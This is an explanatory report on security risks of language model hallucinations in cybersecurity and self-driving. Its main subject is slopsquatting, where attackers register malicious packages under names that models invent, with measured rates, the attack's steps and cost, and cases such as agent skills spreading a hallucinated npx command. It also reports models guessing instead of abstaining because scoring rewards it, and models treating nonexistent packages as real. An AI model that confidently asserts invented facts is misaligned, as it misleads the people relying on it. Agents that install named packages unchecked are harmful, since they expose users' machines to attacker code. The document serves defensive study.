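# Security risks of hallucinating language models in cybersecurity and autonomous vehicles

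## What is a hallucination, and when does it become a security risk?

Language models are neural networks that learn to predict text by training on very large amounts of it. People use them to answer questions, write code and operate other software. They sometimes produce false statements, or names of things that do not exist, in the same fluent prose as the rest of their output. Researchers call this hallucination. In most uses, it wastes a little of the reader's time. In computer security and self-driving vehicles, a program may install, run or steer by the output before anyone sees it. An attacker who can predict the mistake may be able to exploit it.

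OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Security and driving need a slightly wider definition that covers output presented as fact that is false, unsupported by the input, or about something that does not exist. A vision-language model also takes images or video as input, so its description of a camera image can be a hallucination too.

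### The main forms

Five forms matter most in the two settings. The examples here are made up.

| Form | In security work | In driving |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | The model states that version 2.4 of a program fixes a flaw, when the flaw is still there. | The model describes a flashing red light as permission to drive on without stopping. |
| Contradiction of the input | A log records 200 failed logins and no successful one; the model's summary reports a break-in. | The camera image shows a red light; the model's description has it green. |
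| Invented reference | The model recommends a software package that nobody has ever published. | The model justifies a turn by a paragraph of the traffic code that does not exist. |
| Invented object | The model reports a flaw in a function that the program does not contain. | The model reports a pedestrian on an empty road. |
| Missed object | The model lists the administrator accounts on a server and leaves one out. | The model describes a lane as clear with a cyclist in it. |

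Surveys classify hallucinations differently. Some distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the input, from extrinsic ones, which conflict with the outside world. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, illustrates the intrinsic kind with a summary that says the US drug regulator rejected an Ebola vaccine, when the source article reported an approval. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a similar pair of terms from an earlier survey. Factuality errors conflict with verifiable knowledge of the world, and faithfulness errors conflict with the supplied context or instructions.

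A reviewer can catch the imaginary break-in or the imaginary pedestrian by checking the log or the camera image again. Catching an invented package requires looking up its name in a package registry, the public store from which developers install software by name, because nothing in the model's input shows that the package is invented.

### Errors of other kinds

Many failures in software and vehicles don't involve hallucination. If a model writes a loop that stops one item too early but calls only real functions, the code has an ordinary bug. If mud on a lens hides a cyclist and the model accurately describes the picture it received, the fault lies in the sensor. If a model accurately repeats a false claim from a document, the error comes from the document. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) likewise treat hallucinations as one type of error, and point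 out that models avoid many other types, such as misspellings.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. One common definition covers false output, while another covers output with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. Kalai and colleagues can ignore the difference because their analysis assumes training data free of errors. Real training data contains errors, so a model may repeat a popular misconception that its training data supports. That is a hallucination under the first definition but not the second. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use a much broader definition that counts every departure from the correct output, which would include the faulty loop. In the experiments in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, by contrast, an answer can fail to match the reference because the reference list omits a valid alternative,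 so a failed match does not by itself establish a hallucination or identify its cause.

Engineers called a missed object a "false negative" long before language models existed. In driving, it becomes a hallucination in the present sense when the model also presents its account of the scene as complete. Some driving models give no such account, which makes the term harder to apply. A vision-language-action model outputs a trajectory, the path and speed that the vehicle will follow for the next few seconds, and a trajectory makes no claim about what is in the scene. If it passes through a cyclist, the model may have failed to detect the cyclist or may have planned badly around one. An engineer needs to know which error occurred to fix the model, but the trajectory alone does not show this.

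### Why models guess

A model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. The probability of a whole passage $y$ of $T$ tokens is then the product of the steps, as Chen, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models*, set out:

$$P(y)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

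This procedure does not involve looking up facts. After the words "Adam Kalai was born on", a date is by far the most likely continuation, whether or not the training text ever contained the right one. Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for that birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

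One might blame false statements in the training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved that errors would appear even without them. Their proof turns generation into a yes-or-no quiz. Half the items in the quiz are valid statements, drawn as they occur in the training data, and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take the quiz: count a statement as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $E$ is the set of plausible errors. If $V$ is the set of valid statements, the model's own error rate when it writes freely obeys

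$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{quiz}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The middle term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their actual frequency. It should also be small after pretraining, because the initial training on next-token prediction rewards closing this gap. So a model that cannot tell valid statements from invalid ones will write invalid ones, at about twice its error rate on the quiz.

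A model can learn the patterns in spelling and grammar, but arbitrary facts such as birthdays have no pattern to learn. For such facts, the same authors derive a lower bound on the hallucination rate after pretraining, which is roughly the share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items that appeared only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. Country capitals appear many times in training text, and models rarely get them wrong.

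Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that invented references fit this account badly. Authors publicise their articles, so titles tend to recur in the training text and models should get them right, yet made-up citations are a well-known failure. They suggest that neural networks are worse at storing titles than databases are. Software packages seem similar, since their makers advertise them and other programs list them by name. If so, more training text may do little to reduce invented package names, while looking names up in a database would greatly reduce them.

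The floor applies only to the model produced by pretraining. Developers then train it further, partly to reduce hallucination, and nothing in the mathematics stops them from teaching it to abstain when it lacks sufficient grounds for an answer. Guessing survives this stage because most benchmarks reward it. They award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters of its answers wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it abstained more often.

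A penalty changes the arithmetic. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, a guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p-L(1-p)$, which is positive only when

$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. The right penalty depends on how the model is used. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator.

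To test how scoring affects a developer's choices, researchers gave four leading models of late 2025 the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, with and without a precaution. With the precaution, the model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This lowered Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% correct to 61%, so a developer who judges by accuracy would reject the precaution. But when each error lost one point, the precaution raised the model's score from 0.43 to 0.52. When the researchers also stated the scoring rule in the question, the precaution helped all four models at every penalty, including zero. Without it, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than a model that declined every question, even though the question stated the penalty.

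Developers commonly tune models on the preferences of human raters, which also encourages guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a review, holds that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible fabrication earns more reward than an admission of ignorance. There is direct evidence that different rewards can change this behaviour. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that rewards a model for saying "I don't know" when it is uncertain. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. This result supports the incentive account better than the SimpleQA experiment does, because that experiment shows which precautions a scoring rule would favour but not whether developers would follow the rule.

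### Is some error unavoidable?

Xu and colleagues claim that no language model can ever be free of hallucination. Their proof uses a method called diagonalization. It lists every model, at every stage of its training, as a row in an infinite table, and every possible question as a column. Each cell holds that model's answer to that question. The proof then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than what model 1 outputs, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than what model 2 outputs, and so on down the diagonal. A computer could calculate these correct answers, yet every model in the table gets at least one question wrong. A variant of the construction makes each model wrong on infinitely many questions. It follows that self-checking cannot guarantee that a model is free of hallucination, whatever the prompt.

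The proof is sound, but it establishes less than the paper's title suggests. It defines "truth" as a function built to disagree with the models, and nothing shows that questions about software packages or traffic lights resemble that function. The proof requires only that the model be a computable function, so it applies equally to a pocket calculator, which can still be trusted to add. The paper also names concrete tasks that defeat any model working within realistic time limits, such as listing all $2^n$ strings of length $n$ over a two-letter alphabet, but inventing a package name is a different kind of failure.

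Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering, and that their main theorem does not apply once the system draws on external knowledge, such as a database or search engine. They consider it an open problem whether such aids scale to real tasks. They also set aside errors on problems that a model is capable of solving, and most failures in security and driving seem to be of this kind.

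Cossio nonetheless reads the theorem as proof that hallucination is an innate limitation, and concludes that the sensible goal is to manage it rather than eliminate it. Kalai and colleagues deny that the defect is inherent and blame the way developers train and score their models. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. No model will be right about everything, but this does not set a minimum rate for any particular error. For example, a program that checks the registry before it prints a package name can eliminate nonexistent names, even if its other answers do not improve. Under either view, language models should not make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids such as guardrails, a knowledge base or human control, as Xu and colleagues advise.

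### How often current models guess

The company Artificial Analysis tests models independently of their developers. Its benchmark, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes, measures factual recall in business, law, health, science, the humanities and software engineering. The current version has 3,000 questions. Each response counts as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted, and the hallucination rate is

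$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partial}+\text{not attempted}}$$

The rate is how often the model guesses wrong instead of declining when it can't answer a question correctly. A rate of 59% means that the model guessed wrong on 59% of those questions, not that 59% of all its answers are false.

That was the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in November 2026, with 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. This spread is wide for models of broadly similar ability, which suggests that developers can largely choose how much their models guess. The change over time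 suggests the same, since in September Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

For anyone who acts on a model's answers, the share of all responses that are wrong is more useful than the hallucination rate, and the published figures allow a rough estimate. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of questions correctly and guessed on 11% of the rest (its hallucination rate), so a little under 5% of its responses were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 had a 50% hallucination rate and a net score of 48 on the benchmark, which, as Artificial Analysis (2025) set it up, adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each incorrect answer. These figures imply that about 65% of its responses were correct and 17% were wrong. Opus 5.5 therefore got more questions right than Carbon did, but also nearly four times as many wrong. Which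 model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

These rates are hard to generalize. Carbon scores 4% at its medium effort setting and 11% at high. A low rate is also no sign of wide knowledge, since a model can get one by often declining to answer. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has one of the lowest rates on the benchmark at 8%. Developers' own figures may measure something else. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that the first archived version of OpenAI's launch post gave Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company then changed. Artificial Analysis found a rate of 51% within the week, and a gap that wide must come from different questions, a different denominator, or both. A test of factual recall is also only loosely related to how often a model invents a software package or a pedestrian.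 Later sections give the rates that researchers have measured for each.

### From an error to a security risk

A high error rate alone does not create a security risk. Chen and colleagues recount that the technology news site CNET had a generative AI system write articles on personal finance, then reviewed them and found factual errors in more than half. CNET published corrections. The articles were bad journalism, but people read them at their own pace, a correction could repair most of the damage, and no attacker stood to gain from any particular mistake.

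The same kind of error becomes more dangerous as those circumstances are removed. The danger depends partly on whether anything acts on the output. Text on a screen does nothing until a person follows it, but an agent, a language model connected to tools such as a terminal or a browser, can carry out a command without approval of each step. The danger also depends on whether anybody can check the output in time. That depends on the deadline as much as on diligence, and hallucinated text seldom carries any mark that would prompt a check. Finally, some harm cannot be undone. An administrator can delete a hostile package but cannot recall the passwords it has already sent out.

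Whether a hallucination is predictable also matters, though this is easier to overlook. DeepSeek-V3 gave a different birthday on each of three attempts, so nobody could prepare for the next one. But when Kalai and colleagues asked the same model how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, although the correct answer is 1. An adversary can discover a recurring error like this by asking the model, and then wait for it to happen again. Many products also run on the same few models, and Chen and colleagues warn that a failure in one of these models can propagate down the supply chain to everything that depends on it.

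| | Casual chat | Security work | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anything act on the output? | Only if the reader decides to | Often: a developer or an agent installs, runs or blocks something | Yes, wherever the model helps to steer |
| Can anyone check in time? | Usually; there is rarely a deadline | Yes, but an agent may proceed without a check | Hardly; the margin may be under a second |
| Can the harm be undone? | Mostly | In part; stolen data stays stolen | Not after a collision |
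| Do errors repeat predictably? | Sometimes, with little consequence | Yes, when many users receive the same invented name | Possibly, when many vehicles run the same model past the same scene |
| Can an adversary exploit them? | Seldom worth the trouble | Yes, by supplying the thing that the model invented | In principle, by changing what the camera sees |

The columns describe typical cases. A person who follows invented advice about a drug dose in a casual chat may suffer permanent harm, while a security analyst who asks a model to explain an old report risks very little. A driving system can also fail badly without any adversary. Engineers call that a safety problem rather than a security problem, though the model's error may be identical.

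### Two worked examples

The numbers in both examples are illustrations, not measurements.

Suppose developers and agents make 100,000 install requests on a model's advice, and 4% of the requests name packages that do not exist. Those 4,000 installs fail, and each wastes a minute or so and produces an error message. Now suppose a single invented name accounts for 1% of those 4,000 requests, and an attacker registers a package under that name. Those 40 requests now succeed. If each comes from a different machine, and the package runs its code on installation, 40 machines run hostile code.

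The number of victims is the product of the requests, the share of invented names and the concentration on one name:

$$100{,}000\times0.04\times0.01=40$$

Quality statistics leave out the last factor. If the 4,000 requests had named 4,000 different packages, the same registration would have caught one machine. If ten names accounted for 1% each, an attacker who registered all ten would catch 400. The 40 installs are also the least likely to attract attention, because they look like any other successful install and make up 0.04% of the total, while the other 3,960 requests fail visibly.

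For the second example, take a driving model that makes ten decisions a second and is right 99.99% of the time. That is 3.6 errors in the 36,000 decisions it makes each hour. An obvious remedy is to have the vehicle act on a detection, such as a pedestrian ahead, only when it appears in three decisions in a row. If errors are independent, the chance of three in a row is $0.0001^3$, or one in a trillion, and a false reaction happens about once in 28 million hours of driving.

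Errors in successive decisions are probably not independent. The decisions are a tenth of a second apart and the camera images are nearly the same, so a model that mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian in one image will probably do so again in the next. If the overall error rate stays at 0.01% but each error has a 90% chance of being repeated in the next decision, the 3.6 errors an hour arrive in runs that average ten decisions, which makes 0.36 runs an hour. Since 81% of these runs last for at least three decisions, the vehicle reacts falsely about 0.29 times an hour, or once every three and a half hours. The rule also delays the response to real pedestrians by two-tenths of a second, during which a vehicle travelling at 108 km/h covers six metres.

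The SimpleQA experiment gives some idea of how often real errors repeat in text. Each model answered every question twice and abstained unless its two answers agreed. The scores that Kalai and colleagues published for the unmodified questions imply that wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for OpenAI's GPT-5, and from 47% to 15% for xAI's Grok 4. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 they fell only from 30% to 20%. Roughly a third to two-thirds of the errors therefore remained after the agreement check.

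## How do attackers use software packages that language models invent?

Most programs depend on packages, which are software that other people have published for reuse. Python developers get them mainly from the PyPI registry, and JavaScript developers from npm. Both registries give an unused name to the first person who claims it. Anyone with an email address can publish a package, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads (Churilov, 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*). An attacker can therefore make an invented package real by registering its name.

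### From a name to running code

A developer installs a package by typing `pip install` or `npm install` and a name. The package manager, which runs the command, looks up the name in the registry. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails with an error. If somebody has, the package manager downloads a suitable version of the package, along with its dependencies (the other packages it needs). The package manager does not check whether the package does what the developer expects.

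Installing a package can also run code. The security company Koi Security says that npm automatically runs any "preinstall" script in a package, even if the package is a dependency of a dependency. A package without such a script can still run code when a program first imports it. Either way, the code has the developer's permissions, so it can read the passwords, access tokens and source code that the developer can read.

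The term slopsquatting combines "slop", a word for poor AI output, with typosquatting, an older attack. The attacker asks one or more models ordinary programming questions, looks for package names in the answers that nobody has registered, and publishes malicious packages under those names. Later, a model gives one of the names to a developer who asks a similar question. When the developer or an agent runs the install command, the attacker's code runs on the machine. The attacker never has to contact the victim or break into anything. Registration is free, so the only cost is querying the models, which Churilov puts at about $1,160 for some 200,000 answers from five models.

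In typosquatting, an attacker registers a misspelling of a popular package and waits for someone to mistype the name. Dependency confusion, which the security researcher Alex Birsan made public in 2021, exploits companies that keep internal packages on a private registry. The attacker registers the same name on the public registry, and a package manager that checks both may install the attacker's package, especially if it has a higher version number. The name an attacker registers can therefore come from a likely typing mistake, a company's internal code or a language model. It is hard to tell how common slopsquatting is because a malicious package seldom shows which of these sources the attacker used.

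### The first tests

The security researcher Bar Lanyado described the attack in 2023. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* (2024), Lanyado recalls asking GPT-3.5 Turbo 457 questions. The model recommended at least one nonexistent package for almost 30% of them. In a follow-up, Lanyado asked four models more than 40,000 questions, according to SecurityWeek.

One name that came up repeatedly was `huggingface-cli`. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has a command-line tool of that name, but developers install it as part of the `huggingface_hub` package. Lanyado registered `huggingface-cli` on PyPI as an empty package. According to ITPro's *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages*, he also published a dummy package for comparison, to estimate how many downloads came from people rather than automated scanners.

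Lanyado counted 30,000 downloads in three months. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* reports more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024, but says it is unclear whether generated code caused them. That doubt is reasonable, because someone who knew the tool's name might well guess the same command. Better evidence that the mistake reached real software comes from a news report in the AI Incident Database, which says that Alibaba's installation instructions for a project called GraphTranslator contained the wrong command. If the package had been malicious, anyone who followed those instructions would have installed it.

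In *We Have a Package for You!*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues reported the first large measurement of how often models invent packages. They had 16 models write 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. The average share of named packages that did not exist was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models. Headlines still use the average over both groups, 19.7% or "nearly one in five". The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

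An attacker also needs the names to recur. TechRadar's *"Slopsquatting" attacks are using AI-hallucinated names resembling popular libraries to spread malware* cites a finding that 58% of invented names came up more than once in ten runs. However, Churilov notes that 81% of the distinct names in the 2024 data each came from only one model, so an attacker who registered one of those would have reached only that model's users.

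### How often newer models invent packages

In April 2026, Churilov gave the same questions to five newer models and asked each for one answer per question. About half of the 39,969 questions came from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model had written the rest. The models produced 199,840 answers.

The first three versions of Churilov's results gave rates of 4.62% to 6.10% and a list of 127 names that all five models invented, 53 of which an outsider could still register. These numbers continue to appear elsewhere, for example in *幽靈依賴*, an article by 張 (2026) on Taiwan's Yam News. Churilov withdrew them in version 4, from November 2026. The earlier versions had compared the names with package lists from 2025, which missed newer packages. They had also counted correct code as hallucination. For example, Python programs import the package Pillow under the name `PIL`, so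 a model that writes `import PIL` is correct.

For version 4, Churilov checked every remaining name against the live registries. He looked up each name through two interfaces, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted it as absent only if all four lookups showed it was absent. For packages that did exist, he used creation dates to check whether they existed when the model named them. These corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

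| Model | Invented, share of package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with an invented package | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

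GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per mention but the lowest per answer, mainly because it refused to answer or returned no usable code for nearly a third of the questions. All five models invented package names more often in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the 2024 result. They also invented more names when answering questions written by a language model than questions from Stack Overflow, so a test that uses only forum questions may understate the problem.

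The open model, DeepSeek V3.2, now does about as well as the commercial ones, a large improvement on the 2024 average for open models. The best models don't seem to have improved. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model of 2024, invented 3.59% of the packages it suggested, compared with 3.63% for the best model Churilov tested. The comparison may even favor the newer models, because Churilov removed false alarms that the 2024 figures probably still contain.

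There are now 104 names that all five models invented, 88 for Python packages and 16 for JavaScript packages. They make up under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names, but Churilov's counts imply that they account for 42% of all mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363). Each came up 26 times on average, while the other invented names averaged fewer than two mentions. An attacker can therefore ignore most of the names that the models invent.

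The first worked example in the previous section assumed that a single name drew 1% of the invented requests. By these counts, the average name on the list of 104 drew about 0.4%, which would cut the 40 infected machines in that example to about 16. The most frequent names would lead to more infections than the average, but an outsider cannot register all of them. Four, such as `@ember/service`, have a prefix belonging to an organization that controls everything published under it.

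Of the 104 names, 54 differ by a single character from an existing package, which makes them look like typosquats. Some of this resemblance is probably coincidence, because npm holds about 4.2 million names and PyPI about 857,000, so a short, plausible name is likely to be close to an existing one.

Developers have since replaced the five models tested. The models answered from memory, without the web search or registry access that many coding agents have, and GPT-5.4-mini ran at its lowest reasoning setting. The questions had been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make the rates too low. Other errors raise the rates, because the study counts some rare import names as inventions when they differ from the package name. The study also asked each question only once, so it shows which invented names the models share but not how reliably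 the same question produces the same name.

### Does anyone register the names?

In November 2026, Churilov checked how many of the 2,282 invented names had become real packages and found that 25, or about 1%, had done so in roughly six months. One had contained malware, which npm removed. Another was an empty placeholder that its publisher described as a reservation, and a third had no code. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, which could be attacks, precautions by defenders or honest projects. As registries grow, some plausible names would be taken even if no model had produced them. The study has no comparison group of equally plausible names that the models did not invent, so it doesn't show how many of the 25 registrations had any connection to language models.

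An accident did allow another kind of comparison. On 30 April 2026, a day after confidentially sending the list of shared names to PyPI and the security company Socket, Churilov mistakenly published it in a public code repository, where it stayed for six months. If publication attracts attackers, they should have registered the published names more often than similar unpublished ones.

In the main test, which matched names by frequency and length, attackers and others did not register published names more often than unpublished ones. They registered none of 87 published names and 2 of 101 unpublished ones that four of the five models had invented. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of publication runs from a fall of 6.9 percentage points to a rise of 2.5. Churilov had fixed the test in writing before looking at the registries, which makes the result more credible, but the result is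 weak evidence that publishing such names is safe. The study could detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%, and few people may have noticed the list, whose archived copy had 20 downloads. The one published name that anyone registered was among the 13 that Churilov had printed in the paper itself, where more people would have seen it, although a single case proves little.

Churilov also found that the models suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the tests began, even though the registries had removed the malicious packages. Churilov counts these names separately from the hallucinations because the packages had once existed, but the difference hardly matters to a developer. On npm, 13 of the names now lead to harmless placeholders.

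### A name that spread by copying

A single hallucination can reach many machines without any model generating it again. In October 2025 someone added 47 "agent skills" to a public repository on the code-hosting site GitHub. An agent skill is a text file containing instructions for an AI agent on how to do a particular kind of task. A language model had written the 47 files, and at least two of them included instructions to run a package called `react-codeshift`, which did not exist. The name looks like a blend of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

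Other users copied the files, and by 14 January 2026, 237 repositories contained the package name. On that date, Eriksen (2026) reported in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* having registered the name as a harmless placeholder. About a hundred of the repositories were direct copies of the original. One user had pasted the file into more than 30 projects, and somebody had translated it into Japanese. All the repositories got the name from the same commit, and apparently nobody who copied it had checked whether the package existed.

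The files used `npx`, a command that downloads a package and runs it in one step after asking for confirmation. A new npm package normally gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day from mirrors and security scanners, and then none. Eriksen saw `react-codeshift` get about 74 on the first day and then between one and four a day. He attributes these later downloads to agents following the instructions, which is likely, though a person following them would produce the same downloads. Some retellings exaggerate the case. 張 says that 237 repositories downloaded the package within weeks of its registration, but those repositories contained the name before it was registered, and the package got only a few downloads a day after the first.

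Even a capable model may not flag a nonexistent package named in its instructions. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models with a request for help that named a nonexistent npm package as though it were real. Sixteen responded as if the package existed. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an install command, a list of configuration options and a security tip. The model with the lowest hallucination rate in the study attributed another nonexistent package to Microsoft, which gives readers less reason to look it up. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) got a better result from a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. When they asked for ten made-up packages by name, it used only one as given and replaced six with real packages. The difference may be due to how believable the names were.

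### Which malicious campaigns used invented names?

Trend Micro's *Slopsquatting* defines the attack as registering fictitious package names that language models generate. By that definition, a malicious package with a plausible name counts as slopsquatting only if there is some sign that a model produces the name.

PhantomRaven is the campaign most often cited as slopsquatting. Koi Security reported in October 2025 that it included 126 npm packages with more than 86,000 downloads. The packages' own code only printed "Hello, world!", but each package listed a dependency by web address instead of by name. This made npm fetch the harmful code from the attacker's server, which security scanners did not check. That code collected email addresses, details of the machine and information about the systems that build and release the victim's software.

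Koi Security states that the attacker chose names that AI assistants hallucinate, but shows no output from any assistant. Its examples have a simpler explanation. One is `unused-imports`, a short form of the real package name `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. ESLint, the tool this package extends, lets developers omit the prefix `eslint-plugin-` in their settings, so people were using the short form long before they could ask language models. Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, identified 88 more packages and also call the names slopsquatting, yet they describe the attacker as betting that developers would leave out part of a real name. Sonatype's *PhantomRaven* (2025), which added 83 packages to the first group, describes them as imitations of brands such as Adobe and Airbnb. It also reports a package with the version number 99.0.0, a common sign of dependency confusion.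 Language models may well produce some of these names, but nobody has shown that the attacker found them this way or that victims installed them because a model suggested them.

The harm is disputed as well. Koi Security wrote that the packages were stealing credentials. In March 2026 Misal and Raj's company, Endor Labs, objected that the packages gathered far more data than a research test needs and were not labelled as research. The packages' author replaced the data-collecting code on one server with a harmless script, and later told Endor Labs that the aim had been to collect evidence for bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reports of security flaws. Endor Labs concluded that no secrets appeared to have left the victims' machines. But *PhantomRaven Wave 5* (2026) describes 33 further packages, published as late as 26 April, and treats them as malicious. The code it reproduces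 collects email addresses, user names and repository names, but not passwords or tokens.

The download count is a poor guide to the number of victims. If each of the first 126 packages drew the 60 to 100 automatic downloads that Eriksen considers normal, scanners and mirrors account for 7,600 to 12,600 of the 86,000 downloads. New versions would have drawn more automatic downloads. The rest could come from people, agents or build servers that install the same package every day.

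Press reports have attributed other campaigns to hallucination on even less evidence. In August 2026, somebody published hundreds of malicious packages on npm in a few days. The headline of Loupia's *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (2026) attributed the campaign to AI hallucinations, but ThaiCERT's *Over 800 Malicious npm Packages Found Distributing Cross-Platform Malware* (2026) calls it typosquatting. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) found that the attacker had built many of the names by combining a few set terms with other words, which does not require names invented by a language model.

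PromptMink, which researchers attribute to a North Korean group, exploits language models' recommendations of real packages. According to 張, the group published working packages with persuasive documentation, written so that models would recommend the packages, and hid the malware in their dependencies. DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack* (2026) notes that the group did not register hallucinated names.

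The closest thing to a confirmed attack is a near miss at the software company Softjourn, described by Churchill (2026) in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*. Churchill recounts that a coding agent recommended an invented package to an engineer, and that an attacker had already registered the name and filled the package with malicious code. Softjourn requires a manual check of any package that an AI recommends, and the engineer stopped after seeing that the repository was a few days old and had almost no downloads. The account is second-hand, but it describes every step of an attack except the last.

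| Case | Did a model invent the name? | What was in the package? | Downloads | Compromise shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `huggingface-cli` | Yes, repeatedly | Nothing; a researcher's test | 15,000 to 30,000 | None |
| `react-codeshift` | Yes, once, and people copied it | Nothing; a researcher's placeholder | About 74, then a few a day | None |
| One npm name in Churilov's study | Yes | Malware, which npm removed | Unknown | None |
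| Softjourn | Yes, by report | Malware, by report | The engineer did not install it | None |
| PhantomRaven | Not shown | Code that collects data | 86,000 for the first 126 packages | Data collection, apparently without secrets |
| August 2026 flood | Not shown | Malware | No count | No named victim |

No one has shown all three steps in any of these cases: a model invented a package name, an attacker registered it, and a victim's machine ran the attacker's code as a result. Such a case could easily go unnoticed, because a victim who finds a malicious package may not remember where its name came from.

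### Do the defences work?

The usual advice is to check that a package exists before installing it. Raj and Sahu built a tool that looks up every package in a model's code on PyPI, then runs a second test on those that exist, examining details such as whether the package links to a source repository. Over 385 runs, the tool flagged 179 names, of which 89 did not exist. An existence check alone would have missed the other 90.

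Raj and Sahu conclude that about half of the package names a small model hallucinates are already on PyPI as squats or low-quality lookalikes, but their list of names suggests a lower share. Of the 90 flags, 36 are for `pil`, and another 18 are for `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`. Python programs correctly import well-known packages under all six names. The tool checks import statements as well as install commands, and it exempts an import name only when PyPI has no package of that name. So up to 54 of the 90 flags may be for correct code. Raj and Sahu also did not check whether each package was malicious.

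When a package's import name differs from its install name, the import name is the wrong one to install, even if a package with that name exists. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up four of the names on 2 September and found that all four exist. For example, someone who wants to extract tables from PDF files needs `tabula-py`, which is imported as `tabula`, but `pip install tabula` fetches an unrelated text formatter last updated in 2012. That package is harmless, but an existence check would also have approved a hostile one.

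The check also rejects good code. An early version of Raj and Sahu's tool gave up on 79% of requests, largely because it mistook import names and fragments of text for packages. After they fixed this, it gave up on about 29% of a larger set of requests. A company's internal packages would cause similar false alarms because they aren't on the public registry. Developers who see many false alarms may stop reading them.

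Checking a package's details catches some malicious packages that checking only for existence misses. Raj and Sahu trained a statistical classifier to do this, but found that flagging packages that show neither a maintainer nor a GitHub link worked just as well. An attacker can easily add a link, and Raj and Sahu did not test the rule against attackers who had. Legitimate new packages may also look suspicious for months.

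Asking a second model does not reliably solve the problem. When Llama 3.1 8B failed, Raj and Sahu gave the request to the larger Llama 3.3 70B, which produced clean code in only 14 of 85 cases and often invented the same names. They recommend using a model from a different family, but this may not always help either, because models from four companies all invented the 104 shared names that Churilov found.

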